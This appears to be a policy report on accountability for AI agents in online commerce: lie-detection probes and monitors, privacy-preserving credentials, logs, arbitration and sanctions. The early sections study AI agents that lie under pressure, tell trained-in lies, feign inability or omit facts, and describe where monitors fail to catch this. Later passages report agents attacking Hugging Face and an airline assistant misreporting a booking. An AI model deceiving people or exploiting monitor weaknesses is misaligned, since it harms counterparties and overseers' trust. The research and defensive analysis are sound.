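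Sales agents may have targets to meet, so lies under pressure are a particular problem for them. Natarajan and colleagues found that Apollo's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of such lies, meaning it usually scored honest answers higher than lies. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten sets of lies, the standard probe averaged 0.689, and choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, and they used a small model. The results still suggest that the host of a sales agent should train its probe on exaggerations and invented quotes instead of general falsehoods.

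Lies that a model learned in training were harder still to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained two models to behave in ways they would deny, such as inventing academic citations or subtly promoting themselves over rival products. The researchers tested the monitor that reads reasoning, Apollo's probe and two other detectors. In one, called Did-You-Lie, they ask the model whether it lied and apply a probe to its yes-or-no answer. In the other, they ask 50 unrelated questions and look for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer yes.

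| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | Trained-in lies caught if false alarms stay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 5% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Monitor reading the reasoning | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 | – |

The last column follows from the definition of balanced accuracy. The monitor has no entry there because the researchers didn't set its threshold at a 1% false alarm rate. Its two figures for lies on instruction are for the two models before the extra training. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained-in lies, so their scores could partly distinguish those lies from honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary answers was in the wrong place to separate the two.

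The comparison favours the monitor because the researchers kept only cases where the model's reasoning showed that it had the true information. They did this to make sure that the models were lying and not mistaken. But this rule would have excluded any case where a model lied without mentioning the truth in its reasoning, and the monitor would probably have missed those lies.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes pick up instead of deception. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, and tested eight earlier probes on the answers. Many failed, especially when true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character.

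The researchers then built tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The test compares "(13)", which is correct but ignores the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which follows the instruction but is wrong. A probe that detects obedience will rate "[11]" as more honest. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, although a new probe trained partly on such conflicts passed them all. The weakness matters on a marketplace because an agent whose seller has told it to call every battery excellent is obeying when it lies.

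Monitors can also miss an agent that pretends to be unable to do something, such as a company's support agent that falsely tells a customer it can't issue refunds. Hopkins and colleagues gave models extra training to recognise lies in transcripts. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised feigned inability. Larger models with no special training often did better than the trained detectors, so an operator may gain more from a stronger monitor than from a specialised one.

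A lie detector also tests only what an agent asserts, so it can miss omissions and vague answers like those the impostors gave in the Among Us games. Milkowski and Weninger logged each player's private reasoning next to its public statements. If an operator has both, a monitor can look for important facts, such as a car's flood damage, that appear in the reasoning but not in the message.

### When the operator profits from the lie

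The company best placed to detect a lie may also profit from it. If the laptop agent's operator takes a commission on each sale, a monitor that stops false claims about batteries will cost it money. Each flag also leaves a record that the operator was warned, so an operator that intends to ignore the flags is better off without a monitor.

Sometimes a developer wants its model to give false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested lie detection on Chinese models that give false answers because of censorship, including three that scored below 30% for honesty. Such a developer could use a probe to detect false answers but would have no reason to correct them.

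A host that serves thousands of operators has less at stake in any one sale, so it may be a more neutral monitor than the seller's operator. But the operators are its customers and could move to a host that monitors less.

### What could reach the counterparty

An outside auditor could examine an agent's reasoning and activations and publish a report. Companies resist giving auditors this access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues report that access was limited even after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

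An auditor may, however, need access to only part of a model. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on familiar types of lies, probes that used only text and word probabilities from 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90. Probes that used activations from a single layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Using more layers added almost nothing on average. A company that won't open its whole model to an auditor might agree to share the activations from one layer.

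Access to activations also makes it harder to give the auditor false evidence. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a company that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers could detect this no better than chance, but an auditor who also saw activations did considerably better. The models were small classifiers with five inputs, so the result may not carry over to language models.

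An audit describes an agent in general, but a buyer wants to know about one conversation. A host could run a monitor on each conversation and sign the result, along with a digest of the messages and the monitor's version. The buyer could check that the digest matches the messages it received, without seeing the seller's instructions. The marketplace would have to choose the monitor, because otherwise the operator could pick a lenient one. Attestation could show that the host ran the chosen monitor.

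A clean result is stronger evidence of honesty when the monitor catches more lies. Suppose one in ten of a seller's claims is a lie. If the monitor catches 73% of lies and has a false alarm rate of 1%, a claim it doesn't flag has about a 3% chance of being a lie. If it catches only 5% of lies, as Apollo's probe might with lies a model has been trained to tell, the chance stays close to 10%.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed a broader form of disclosure in August, after a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies and regulators. Under their plan, developers would publish a "model deployment card" every quarter about how their models behave in real use. Existing model cards rely mainly on tests before release, which can miss rare behaviour. The new cards could include:

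- how often models oversell or cheat
- how honest they are toward users
- how often people misuse them
- attempts by agents to escape or collude inside the developer's own company

Some of this information would be public, and some would be available only to auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues argued that the cards would be cheap to produce because developers already had most of the data. They hoped that one developer would publish a card first and put pressure on the others, which implies that none had done so by then.

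A buyer would learn little from the cards about a particular seller's agent, since the same model can behave differently under different instructions. The proposed honesty measure also covers only honesty toward users, and when a seller's agent lies to a buyer, the user is the seller. A model could therefore score well while deceiving everyone its users trade with. Developers could fix this by reporting honesty toward third parties separately.

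A weak monitor would also make a developer's models appear more honest. Suppose a developer reports in its card that the monitor flagged 1.5% of conversations and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If the monitor catches 73% of lies, about 0.7% of the conversations were deceptive. If it catches 5%, then 12.5% were deceptive. A useful card would therefore include the monitor's detection and false alarm rates, measured by someone other than the developer on the kinds of lies that buyers face.

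## Proving what is needed without revealing who is behind an agent

Giving each person one number that their agents must show everywhere would be the simplest way to make people answer for their agents, but it would also let any sites match their records. A forum, a pharmacy and an airline might find that the same person asks about debt, buys sleeping pills and is flying to Oslo on 12 November. Once one site had a delivery address, the others could use it to find the person's name.

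If sites also checked each number with a central register, the register's operator could compile the same history without the sites' help. Hadfield and colleagues compare agent IDs to passports, which link to information about where their holders have been. They warn that central registers leave such information more exposed.

Most sites don't need to know the name of the person behind an agent. A wine shop needs to know that a buyer is an adult, and a marketplace needs to recognise a seller it has suspended. With cryptography, a site can check either of these facts alone, without learning the person's name.

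### Disclosing one fact

Suppose a trade register gives a phone seller a credential containing her name, address, date of birth and licence to sell electronics. With selective disclosure, her agent can show a marketplace only the licence:

1. For each fact, the register adds a long random number and calculates a digest of the two together.
2. The register signs the list of digests and gives the seller the list, the facts and the random numbers.
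3. Her agent sends the marketplace the signed list, the licence and the random number that goes with it.
4. The marketplace calculates the digest, finds it in the list and checks the register's signature.

The random numbers keep the other facts hidden. Without them, the marketplace could calculate a digest for every possible date of birth, about 36,500 in a century, and see which one was in the list.

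However, the signed list stays the same each time, so two marketplaces could use it to match their records. To prevent this, the register could issue 50 single-use versions, each with different random numbers. The marketplaces could no longer match the lists by themselves, but the register could keep copies and help them.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a site that a statement is true without giving it any other information, so the seller doesn't have to show the list at all. For example, the seller could prove that it has a credential from this register and that the credential includes a licence for electronics.

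A game shows how this can work. A colour-blind man holds a red card and a green card that look the same to him, and a woman claims that she can tell them apart. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If she is guessing, she has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, he can conclude that the cards differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. Real proofs use calculations on large numbers instead of cards.

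A proof has the same limits as a signature. The register may have issued the licence by mistake, a thief may have the seller's secret key, or someone may send a copy of an old proof, which the marketplace needs a one-time number to detect.

Cryptographers first proposed credentials with these properties in the 1980s, according to Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*.

### One seller on two marketplaces

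A marketplace also needs to recognise a seller when she comes back. A pairwise pseudonym is an identifier that stays the same at one site but differs at every other. The seller's software can create one as follows:

1. Her phone generates a secret number, and an issuer certifies it without seeing it.
2. When she joins a marketplace, her phone calculates a code from the secret number and the marketplace's web address. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret.
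3. Her phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof that it used a certified secret and the right address. Without the proof, she could invent as many codes as she liked.

Suppose she sells on two marketplaces:

| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym | 7F3C | B91E |
| Record | 480 sales, 2 complaints | 35 sales, suspended for selling fake headphones |

If she returns to B with a new email address and a new agent, her phone calculates B91E again, and B refuses her. But if the two companies compare these pseudonyms, they find nothing in common.

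The two marketplaces may still link the seller's accounts if she uses the same bank account, phone number or product photographs on both. They could also link them if her agent shows both marketplaces a grant signed with the same key, so she needs a different signing key for each. Adler and colleagues promise only that sites can't link people through the credential itself, and they note that browser fingerprints can already link visits.

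### Tokens that limit use

Some sites only want to limit how often each visitor does something, and anonymous tokens let them do this without recognising the visitor. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) traces these tokens to Privacy Pass, a protocol developed in 2018 to spare users of Tor, which hides internet addresses, from repeated CAPTCHAs. An issuer checks the visitor once and signs a batch of tokens, and sites later accept each token once.

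In one version, the issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. The toy RSA key from earlier, with public numbers 33 and 3 and private number 7, is enough to show how:

1. The visitor's software picks a token number, 4, and a blinding number, 2.
2. It raises 2 to the third power to get 8, multiplies this by 4, and sends the result, 32, to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 32 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, which happens to be 32 again, is its signature.
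4. The software divides 32 by the blinding number and gets 16, which is a valid signature for 4.
5. A site raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, so it accepts the token. It records the number 4 and refuses it in future.

The issuer saw only the number 32. If the visitor had picked token 5 and blinding number 7, the issuer would also have seen 32, because 5 times 343 is 1,715, which leaves a remainder of 32. The issuer therefore can't tell which token it signed, even if the site shows it the token.

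Issuers find it hard to withdraw a batch of tokens once visitors have them. Anonymous Credit Tokens solve this by putting a hidden balance in a single credential. Suppose a forum gives an agent 20 credits and deducts one for each post. The agent proves that it has at least one credit, hands in the credential and receives a new one with a balance of 19. The forum doesn't learn the balance and can't connect the post to earlier ones. If the post is spam, the forum can keep the credential without issuing a new one.

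Schlesinger reports in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google are exploring anonymous credit tokens as a way to limit AI agents. Schlesinger and Meunier published a draft standard, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, in February 2026.

### Vouching across the web

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would let one site vouch to another for a visitor. Mozilla describes two roles. An Anchor is a site that has evidence that a user is hard to duplicate, such as a paid subscription, and gives the user endorsement tokens. A Moderator sets limits for one or more sites and exchanges an endorsement for a credential with an adjustable hidden balance.

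The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts issued the endorsement, but not which one. Otherwise, a site could learn where else its visitors have accounts. With ten Anchors, there are 1,024 possible combinations of accounts, which is enough to help single people out. But this also means the Moderator can't give more initial access to someone with a strong endorsement. It has to set everyone's starting limit to suit its weakest Anchor, then raise it for visitors who behave well.

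An agent could use its user's credentials, and the user would then lose access if the agent misbehaved. Or the agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for all its agents. *Building an open Agentic Internet* suggests that a shop could vouch for a customer it knows from past purchases, so that the customer's agent could present the shop's token elsewhere. All this is still a plan, and Mozilla says many details remain open and the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

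### Proof that a person stands behind an agent

A subscription doesn't show that its holder is one person, since anyone can pay for two. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for this purpose. They set two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and checks regularly that the original holder still has it.
- The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms or trace them to the holder, even if services and issuers work together.

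The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. A state could, for example, issue a credential to everyone with a tax number, after checking documents that people originally had to obtain in person.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. If a marketplace accepts credentials from four issuers, someone who holds all four can open four accounts. Four accounts per person could distort a close vote, but a bot network needs far more.

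They also describe an imaginary marketplace where AI assistants post listings and negotiate. Each assistant can prove that a real person stands behind it without naming that person. If the person doesn't deal with harm the assistant causes, the marketplace suspends the credential, and that person can't verify another assistant there for some time. The marketplace can also see when the same person is behind several bidders, for example when a buyer uses them to send a series of low offers to make a seller doubt what an item is worth.

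Adler and colleagues expect this credential to help even if it is voluntary, because trustworthy principals have a reason to verify their agents, which makes a refusal look suspicious. But people who have no credential, or who distrust the issuers, would look equally suspicious. The credential also can't help a cheated customer sue, since nobody can use it to find the principal.

### AgentKit

The best-known attempt to connect agents to verified people comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. World scans irises to check that each person registers only once. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate proof that they are a unique person to an agent, as Snow (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*.

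Exa's *World AgentKit* explains how the search company Exa uses it to offer free searches:

1. A verified person registers the agent's wallet address, which is derived from its public key, in AgentBook, a list on a blockchain.
2. The agent requests a search without an account. Exa replies with a price and a message containing a one-time number.
3. The agent signs the message.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the address in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous identifier for the person.
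5. If that person's agents have made fewer than 100 free searches this month, the search is free. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Browserbase similarly reserves some of its browsers for agents with a verified person behind them. World also ran a demonstration in which agents could claim 500 free hats, one per verified human. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that all 500 went to buyers in four countries and that creating extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for more hats. The demonstration shows that the limit applies across one person's agents, but it is a poor test of fraud because few people would buy someone else's World ID to get a hat.

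In an interview with DL News, an engineer at the World Foundation called AgentKit "fully privacy-preserving and anonymous". Exa doesn't learn the person's name, but an anonymous identifier can still link a person's activities. *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, by bykamo, describes how the blockchain records a link between the agent's address and the person's identifier at registration. The discount code for the hat ended in the same eight characters as that identifier.

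These two accounts suggest that AgentBook returns the same identifier to every site, and neither mentions a separate identifier for each site. If it does return the same one, the phone seller's marketplaces could link her records even if she used a different agent on each. A marketplace that promises its users that their records can't be linked this way should ask World whether the identifier differs between sites before adopting AgentKit.

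### A registered pseudonym with the name in escrow

Participants in the August 2026 workshop reported by Hadfield and colleagues wanted a way to find an agent's principal, the person or company behind it, after serious harm. In their design, the agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier that, like a licence plate, means little to others who see it but lets the registry trace the principal.

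The agent also registers a profile with four kinds of information:

- a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's provider, its models and the evaluations they have been through
- the identity of the principal
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
- other details that depend on the setting, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

The counterparty can choose to ignore an agent's identity, confirm only that its identifier is registered, or ask the agent for permission to see particular parts of its profile. A hotel might only confirm that an agent is registered if the agent is booking one room, but ask to see its authorisation if it is booking forty. Hadfield and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for actions such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

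A neutral third party could hold sensitive data in escrow, including the link between the identifier and the principal. It would disclose some or all of the data only if the agent had caused harm, and only through due process of law. Escrow is optional in the proposal, but privacy depends heavily on it, because without it the registry might name the principal to any counterparty that asked.

A registry that answers every query also learns which hotels an agent contacts. It could instead give the agent a signed statement each morning to show to hotels. The registry would then learn much less, but a hotel might accept an agent for up to a day after the registry had removed it.

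The design needs no new law or government body, because companies could start with existing standards. But as long as registration is voluntary, fraudsters can avoid it, just as they could avoid the IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed.

### Sold and stolen credentials

None of these techniques shows who is using a credential. A person can sell one, and the buyer's agents will produce valid proofs. Adler and colleagues treat this as a serious risk but have no measurements of how often it would happen. They note that people already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA, and they expect similar "authentication farms" if a site lets people use one credential without limit.

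Suppose a credential costs $20 to rent. 1,000 fake reviewers would cost $20,000 on a review site that allows one account per credential, but only $20 on a site that allows any number. Regular checks on the holder also make renting less useful, because a rented credential stops working at the next check. An easy replacement procedure helps people whose phones are stolen, but it also lets someone sell a credential and get another unless the issuer cancels the old one.

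*PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts that people would farm PACT tokens too, and that companies would respond by requiring approved hardware. Mozilla opposes such a requirement because it would let device manufacturers decide which software people could use. Mozilla thinks email addresses, phone numbers and subscriptions are scarce enough, whereas Adler and colleagues argue that phone numbers and email addresses are not, but they are solving different problems. A site can tolerate someone using five phone numbers to load five times as many pages, but someone who used them to cast five votes could change a result.

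### Issuers and sites that pool their data

The table shows what companies could learn if they compared the identifiers and credentials they had received:

| | Can two sites link a person's visits? | Can a site and the issuer find out who it was? |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Selective disclosure with one signed list | Yes | Yes |
| Selective disclosure with single-use lists | No | Yes |
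| Workshop identifier | No, if it differs at each site | Yes, with the registry's or escrow holder's data |
| Personhood credential | No | No |
| Blind-signed token | No | No |

The last two rows assume that the systems work as designed. A dishonest issuer of blind-signed tokens could use a different key for each visitor and recognise the tokens by the key that verifies them, so everyone needs a way to check that they have the same public key. Timing can also identify a visitor. If an issuer signs only one batch of tokens between 3 and 4 a.m. and a site receives a token a minute later, the two can guess whose it is. The visitor's software can reduce this risk by collecting tokens well before it needs them.

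Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022. According to Mozilla, the party that checks the device and the party that issues the token could track users if they worked together. This risk may be acceptable when the parties are a few companies with contracts, but not when any website can play either role.

### People whom nobody vouches for

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. World doesn't require documents, but people have to live near one of its iris scanners and be willing to use it. It claims only about 18 million verified people, and The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that regulators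 and courts in several countries have acted against its collection of iris data.

PACT would let people without an endorsement solve a CAPTCHA or create an account instead, so Mozilla expects them to be no worse off than today. But Mozilla says bots now solve CAPTCHAs better than people do. Relying on this fallback would let bots in, while removing it would shut out honest visitors who have no endorsement. The critic of PACT adds that archive crawlers, internet researchers and news feed readers are legitimate visitors with no issuer to vouch for them.

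Adler and colleagues suggest requiring credentials only for additional features. For example, a forum could let anyone read and post but require a credential to vote. A marketplace could accept a refundable deposit in place of a credential, which would admit people without identity documents but exclude those who can't afford the deposit.

### One person with thousands of agents

Proving that a person is behind an agent doesn't limit how many agents that person has, so sites have to count by person, not by agent. On Exa, for example, someone with 1,000 registered agents still gets only 100 free searches in total. A review site could likewise accept only one review of each product per person, whichever agent wrote it.

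If an operator copies an agent along with its credential, Anonymous Credit Tokens also prevent the copies from using that credential at the same time. Each use invalidates the credential and produces a replacement, which only one copy can use next.

Personhood credentials don't suit a travel company that legitimately runs thousands of agents, since no employee should have to answer personally for them all. The workshop design allows a company to be the principal. Hadfield and colleagues want the design to record which agents descend from which, and to cover agents that split, merge or exist for only 20 milliseconds, but they don't explain how. They also don't specify whether two agents with the same principal would show a marketplace the same identifier. If the identifiers differ, the marketplace needs another way to link the agents, such as a second code for the principal that is specific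 to that marketplace.

### Offenders who move to another site

The phone seller's suspension from marketplace B doesn't affect her on A, where buyers still see 480 sales and two complaints. Keeping the two records separate protects her privacy but also hides her fraud. She could prove to B that the record on A is hers when she wants credit for it, but she would never volunteer B's record to A.

Sites could reduce this problem by sharing a PACT Moderator. Bad behaviour on one site would lower the hidden balance in a visitor's credential and restrict the visitor's access to all the sites, without any of them learning where the visitor had been. An offender with a spare endorsement might still exchange it for a fresh credential, so Anchors have to issue endorsements sparingly. One site's mistake would also restrict an innocent visitor's access to all the others, and she might not know which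 site to complain to.

Marketplaces could instead publish a shared list of the pseudonyms they have suspended for fraud. Before a seller joined another marketplace, her phone would have to prove in zero knowledge that her secret did not produce any pseudonym on the list. The seller of fake headphones could not produce this proof, while an honest seller could do so without revealing where else she trades. But the proofs would take more computation as the list grew, and the marketplaces would have to trust one another's judgements about fraud. A suspended seller could also get around the list with a credential from a second issuer, because it would contain a different secret.

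## Records, disclosure of identity, sanctions and appeals

A marketplace that can recognise a seller without knowing her name must still decide what to store about her trades, when someone may learn who she is, and what to do if her agent appears to have lied. It needs records first, because without them neither the accuser nor the accused can prove much.

### What to record

In August 2026, a customer asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her flight from New York to Los Angeles but keep her flight home. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), the assistant told her the return flight remained booked, but the refund record showed Delta had cancelled both flights. She could show the contradiction because she had both the message and the refund confirmation.

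A log should likewise store what an agent said separately from what the booking system did. For the flight to Oslo, a useful log would contain:

- every message between the assistant and the airline, with the time
- the grant that the assistant presented, the key that signed each request and the result of each check
- the price and terms that the assistant accepted
- what the booking and payment systems then did
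- any warnings from a monitor, and what staff decided about them

The log's timestamps help distinguish deception from error, because they show whether a correction reached the agent before or after it made a false statement. The log should not include passwords, full card numbers or raw recordings of typing, because these would be more useful to a thief than to an investigator.

The airline can't see the traveller's instructions or the model's reasoning. It can therefore require operators, as a condition of admission, to keep their own records for an agreed period and to stop deleting them once someone complains. Having each party keep its own log and give the other a digest of it is safer than sharing one log, which would be easier to search but would create the same privacy risk as a central register.

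### Detecting changes to a log

Someone who is losing a dispute has a reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Software calculates each digest from the new entry and the previous digest, so a change to an early entry alters the later digests too. In a toy version, the software multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits:

| Entry | Original amount | Digest | Edited amount | Digest |
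|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 362 | 62 | 382 | 82 |
| Baggage fee | 40 | 74 | 40 | 14 |
| Seat fee | 15 | 33 | 15 | 13 |

If the airline gave the assistant the final digest, 33, at the time of sale, the airline can't later present a log with a fare of $382, because that log produces 13. A two-digit digest is short enough that some false logs would also produce 33. Real digests are so long that nobody has a feasible way to find a false log that matches.

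An airline that kept the digests to itself could edit the recorded fare and recalculate the whole chain, so it has to regularly send the latest digest to someone it doesn't control. Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was false from the start or that an event was never recorded.

### Other people's messages

Suppose the traveller's assistant forwards the airline an email in which a colleague explains that she can't fly because of an operation. The airline now holds the colleague's health information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she has rights over it even though she has never dealt with the airline.

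The GDPR requires the airline to have a legal basis for keeping personal data, to keep only what it needs for a stated purpose, and to tell people what it holds, with some exceptions. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate interest, but health data needs a stricter justification, and the airline would struggle to find one for this email. It should delete the email and keep a note that the assistant sent something irrelevant. People can also ask a company for a copy of their data or ask it to delete the data, although the company may keep what it needs for a legal claim.

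The GDPR sets no general retention period, so each site has to justify its own. The deadline for complaints is a sensible starting point. Card networks commonly give customers about 120 days to dispute a charge, so an airline might keep messages about a booking for six months after the flight, but delete flags after one month if staff have dismissed them. Patterns of deception can take longer to appear, so the airline can delete the messages but keep a count, for example that 18 of an agent's 20 misquotes favoured the agent.

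The airline can delete messages without breaking the hash chain if it builds the chain from digests of the messages, each calculated with a long random number, as in selective disclosure. It deletes the message and its random number but leaves the digest in place, because removing an entry would break the chain.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Two agents can complete a sale without either side keeping a copy of the terms. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit organisation that runs arbitration services, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger to deal with this. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors listed by Cejvan (2026), in *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. In outline, the procedure in American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* is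 as follows:

1. The seller publishes a file that tells agents where to find its terms.
2. Before committing, the buyer's agent downloads the terms and checks them against a digest that the seller has quoted for the sale.
3. If the agent accepts, the payment record includes the digest, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the digest from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

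Suppose a hotel changes its free cancellation deadline from 48 hours to seven days before arrival. A guest who booked under the old terms has a copy that matches the digest, but the hotel's new version doesn't.

The minimum version of the protocol offers much less protection. *The Standard*, part of a preview of the Legal Context Protocol specification, requires the file to contain only a link to the terms and makes the digest optional. The protocol's developers acknowledge that without a digest, the advantage goes to whoever kept better records, typically the larger party. A buyer's agent should therefore save its own copy of the terms whenever a seller doesn't provide a digest.

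The seller can also name a dispute procedure, a jurisdiction and a contact address. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* recommends choosing the procedure by the value of the sale, the trust between the parties and the cost of resolving disputes. For frequent small sales, arbitration would cost more than the sale, so a trusted intermediary can check, before or around the time of payment, that the seller delivered what it promised. Escrow suits large payments, and lists of approved or blocked parties suit long relationships.

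The American Arbitration Association says the protocol proves what the parties agreed but doesn't make the agreement enforceable. It adds in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. The protocol may not help with deception either. If a seller's agent falsely says in a chat that a laptop's battery is good, and the written terms don't mention the battery, the digest of the terms is no evidence of the lie. The parties would need to exchange digests of their messages as well.

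Arbitration also has to be cheap to be useful for a $200 complaint. The association reports that in early tests its AI Arbitrator, which drafts decisions for later review, resolved cases 20–25% faster and cut costs by at least 35% (Faegre Drinker, 2026). But the association initially designed the tool for construction disputes that arbitrators decide on documents alone (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026). Disputes about deception by agents may need more investigation, and even a 35% saving would leave many arbitrations too expensive for small sales.

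A more ambitious proposal, the IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), would let agents file disputes themselves and receive signed decisions, with a record of how the service handled the evidence. It was an early draft, set to expire in April 2026.

### Who may lift a pseudonym

A marketplace can suspend a pseudonymous account or keep the account's deposit without knowing the name behind it. A victim needs the name mainly to sue, and the police need it to investigate. If a third party holds the name in escrow, somebody has to decide when that party may disclose it.

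Courts have the most experience deciding when to disclose an anonymous person's identity. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out what a company must do to identify people who criticise it anonymously online. The company has to try to notify them, specify the statements it objects to and produce enough evidence to support its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. These steps protect innocent people well, but lawyers are expensive and a fraudster can empty an account long before a hearing.

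A platform can decide within minutes whether to disclose an identity, at no cost to the victim, but it can also be fooled or act in its own interest. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who posed as police officers with emergency requests. A platform might disclose a critic's name to please a large advertiser.

Private arbitration of domain-name disputes is one possible model for a middle course. At the World Intellectual Property Organization, a complaint about up to five names costs $1,500 with a single panellist and normally takes about 60 days. The company that registered the name discloses who owns it soon after the complaint arrives, before the panellist has judged the evidence. Someone could therefore pay the fee just to learn who owns a website. An arbitrator for agent disputes should judge the evidence before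 anyone's identity is disclosed.

| | Court | Platform | Private arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often months | Minutes to days | Days to months |
| Cost to the complainant | Often thousands of dollars | Usually nothing | From a small fee to thousands of dollars |
| Main risk of abuse | Rich complainants pressure critics | Forged requests and conflicts of interest | Bias towards companies that bring many cases |
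| Who has to comply | Anyone within the court's reach | The platform itself | Parties that agreed in advance |

In most commercial disputes, the name can stay hidden for longer. The escrow holder can forward the complaint to the principal, who may answer it or pay compensation under the pseudonym. If the principal does neither and an arbitrator finds enough evidence, the escrow holder can give the name only to the complainant. For complaints about forum posts, which usually concern speech, a court should still decide whether to disclose the name.

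An immediate threat to someone's life justifies faster disclosure to the police. Before disclosing anything, the platform should call the police force back on a number it has found independently, which would stop many forged requests. It should also record every disclosure, have someone outside the team review it, and tell the person whose identity was disclosed once that is safe.

### Matching the response to the evidence

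A marketplace shouldn't wait for proof of deception before doing anything, but it also shouldn't close an account because of one flag. Suppose the probability that an accusation is correct is q. A step prevents harm worth H if the accusation is correct and costs an innocent seller C if it is wrong. The step does more good than harm on average if

qH > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(C + H)

For the seller of used laptops, the figures might be:

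| Step | Harm prevented if the accusation is right | Cost if it is wrong | Take the step if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the buyer that the claim about the battery is unverified | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| Hold the payment until the buyer has checked the laptop | $200 | $20 | 9% |
| Suspend the agent for a week | $600 | $400 | 40% |
| Close the seller's account | $2,000 | $8,000 | 80% |

About 17% of flags from the monitor described earlier were correct, so one flag justifies a warning and a hold but not a suspension. When a second, independent check also flagged the agent, the figure rose to 89%, which justifies a suspension. If the second check repeated half of the monitor's false alarms, the figure was only 24%, and the marketplace should go no further than a hold.

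The 89% figure also exceeds the threshold for closing the account, but about one in nine of the affected sellers would be innocent. Once the marketplace has suspended the agent, it loses little by hearing the seller before deciding whether to close the account. The marketplace should also suspend the seller's other agents if there is evidence that the seller ordered the lie. If someone hijacked one agent with planted instructions, the marketplace should suspend only that agent until the operator has fixed it.

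A fair appeal could work like this:

1. The marketplace sends the seller the statement in question, the record that contradicts it and the rule that the agent broke.
2. The seller has five days to reply, while the payment stays on hold.
3. A person who took no part in the first decision reviews the reply.
4. If the seller was right, the marketplace releases the payment, corrects the record and pays for losses that the suspension caused.

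The notice has to reach the seller through a channel the agent doesn't control. Otherwise, a deceptive agent could hide the accusation or answer it with invented evidence. The marketplace can keep the details of its monitor secret, but it can't expect a seller to answer an accusation without seeing the facts behind it.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users challenge a suspension free of charge for at least six months. It also bars them from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. Platforms should also review a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed, because innocent people may give up.

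### United's ban and Delta's rule

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines prohibited outside AI agents from using its website or app without written permission, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. The ban covers searching and booking, even if the customer approves each step. Travel agencies can't use outside agents for United bookings either. Customers may still plan trips with AI tools that don't access United's site or app, and the ban exempts search engines, ordinary browsers and assistive technology.

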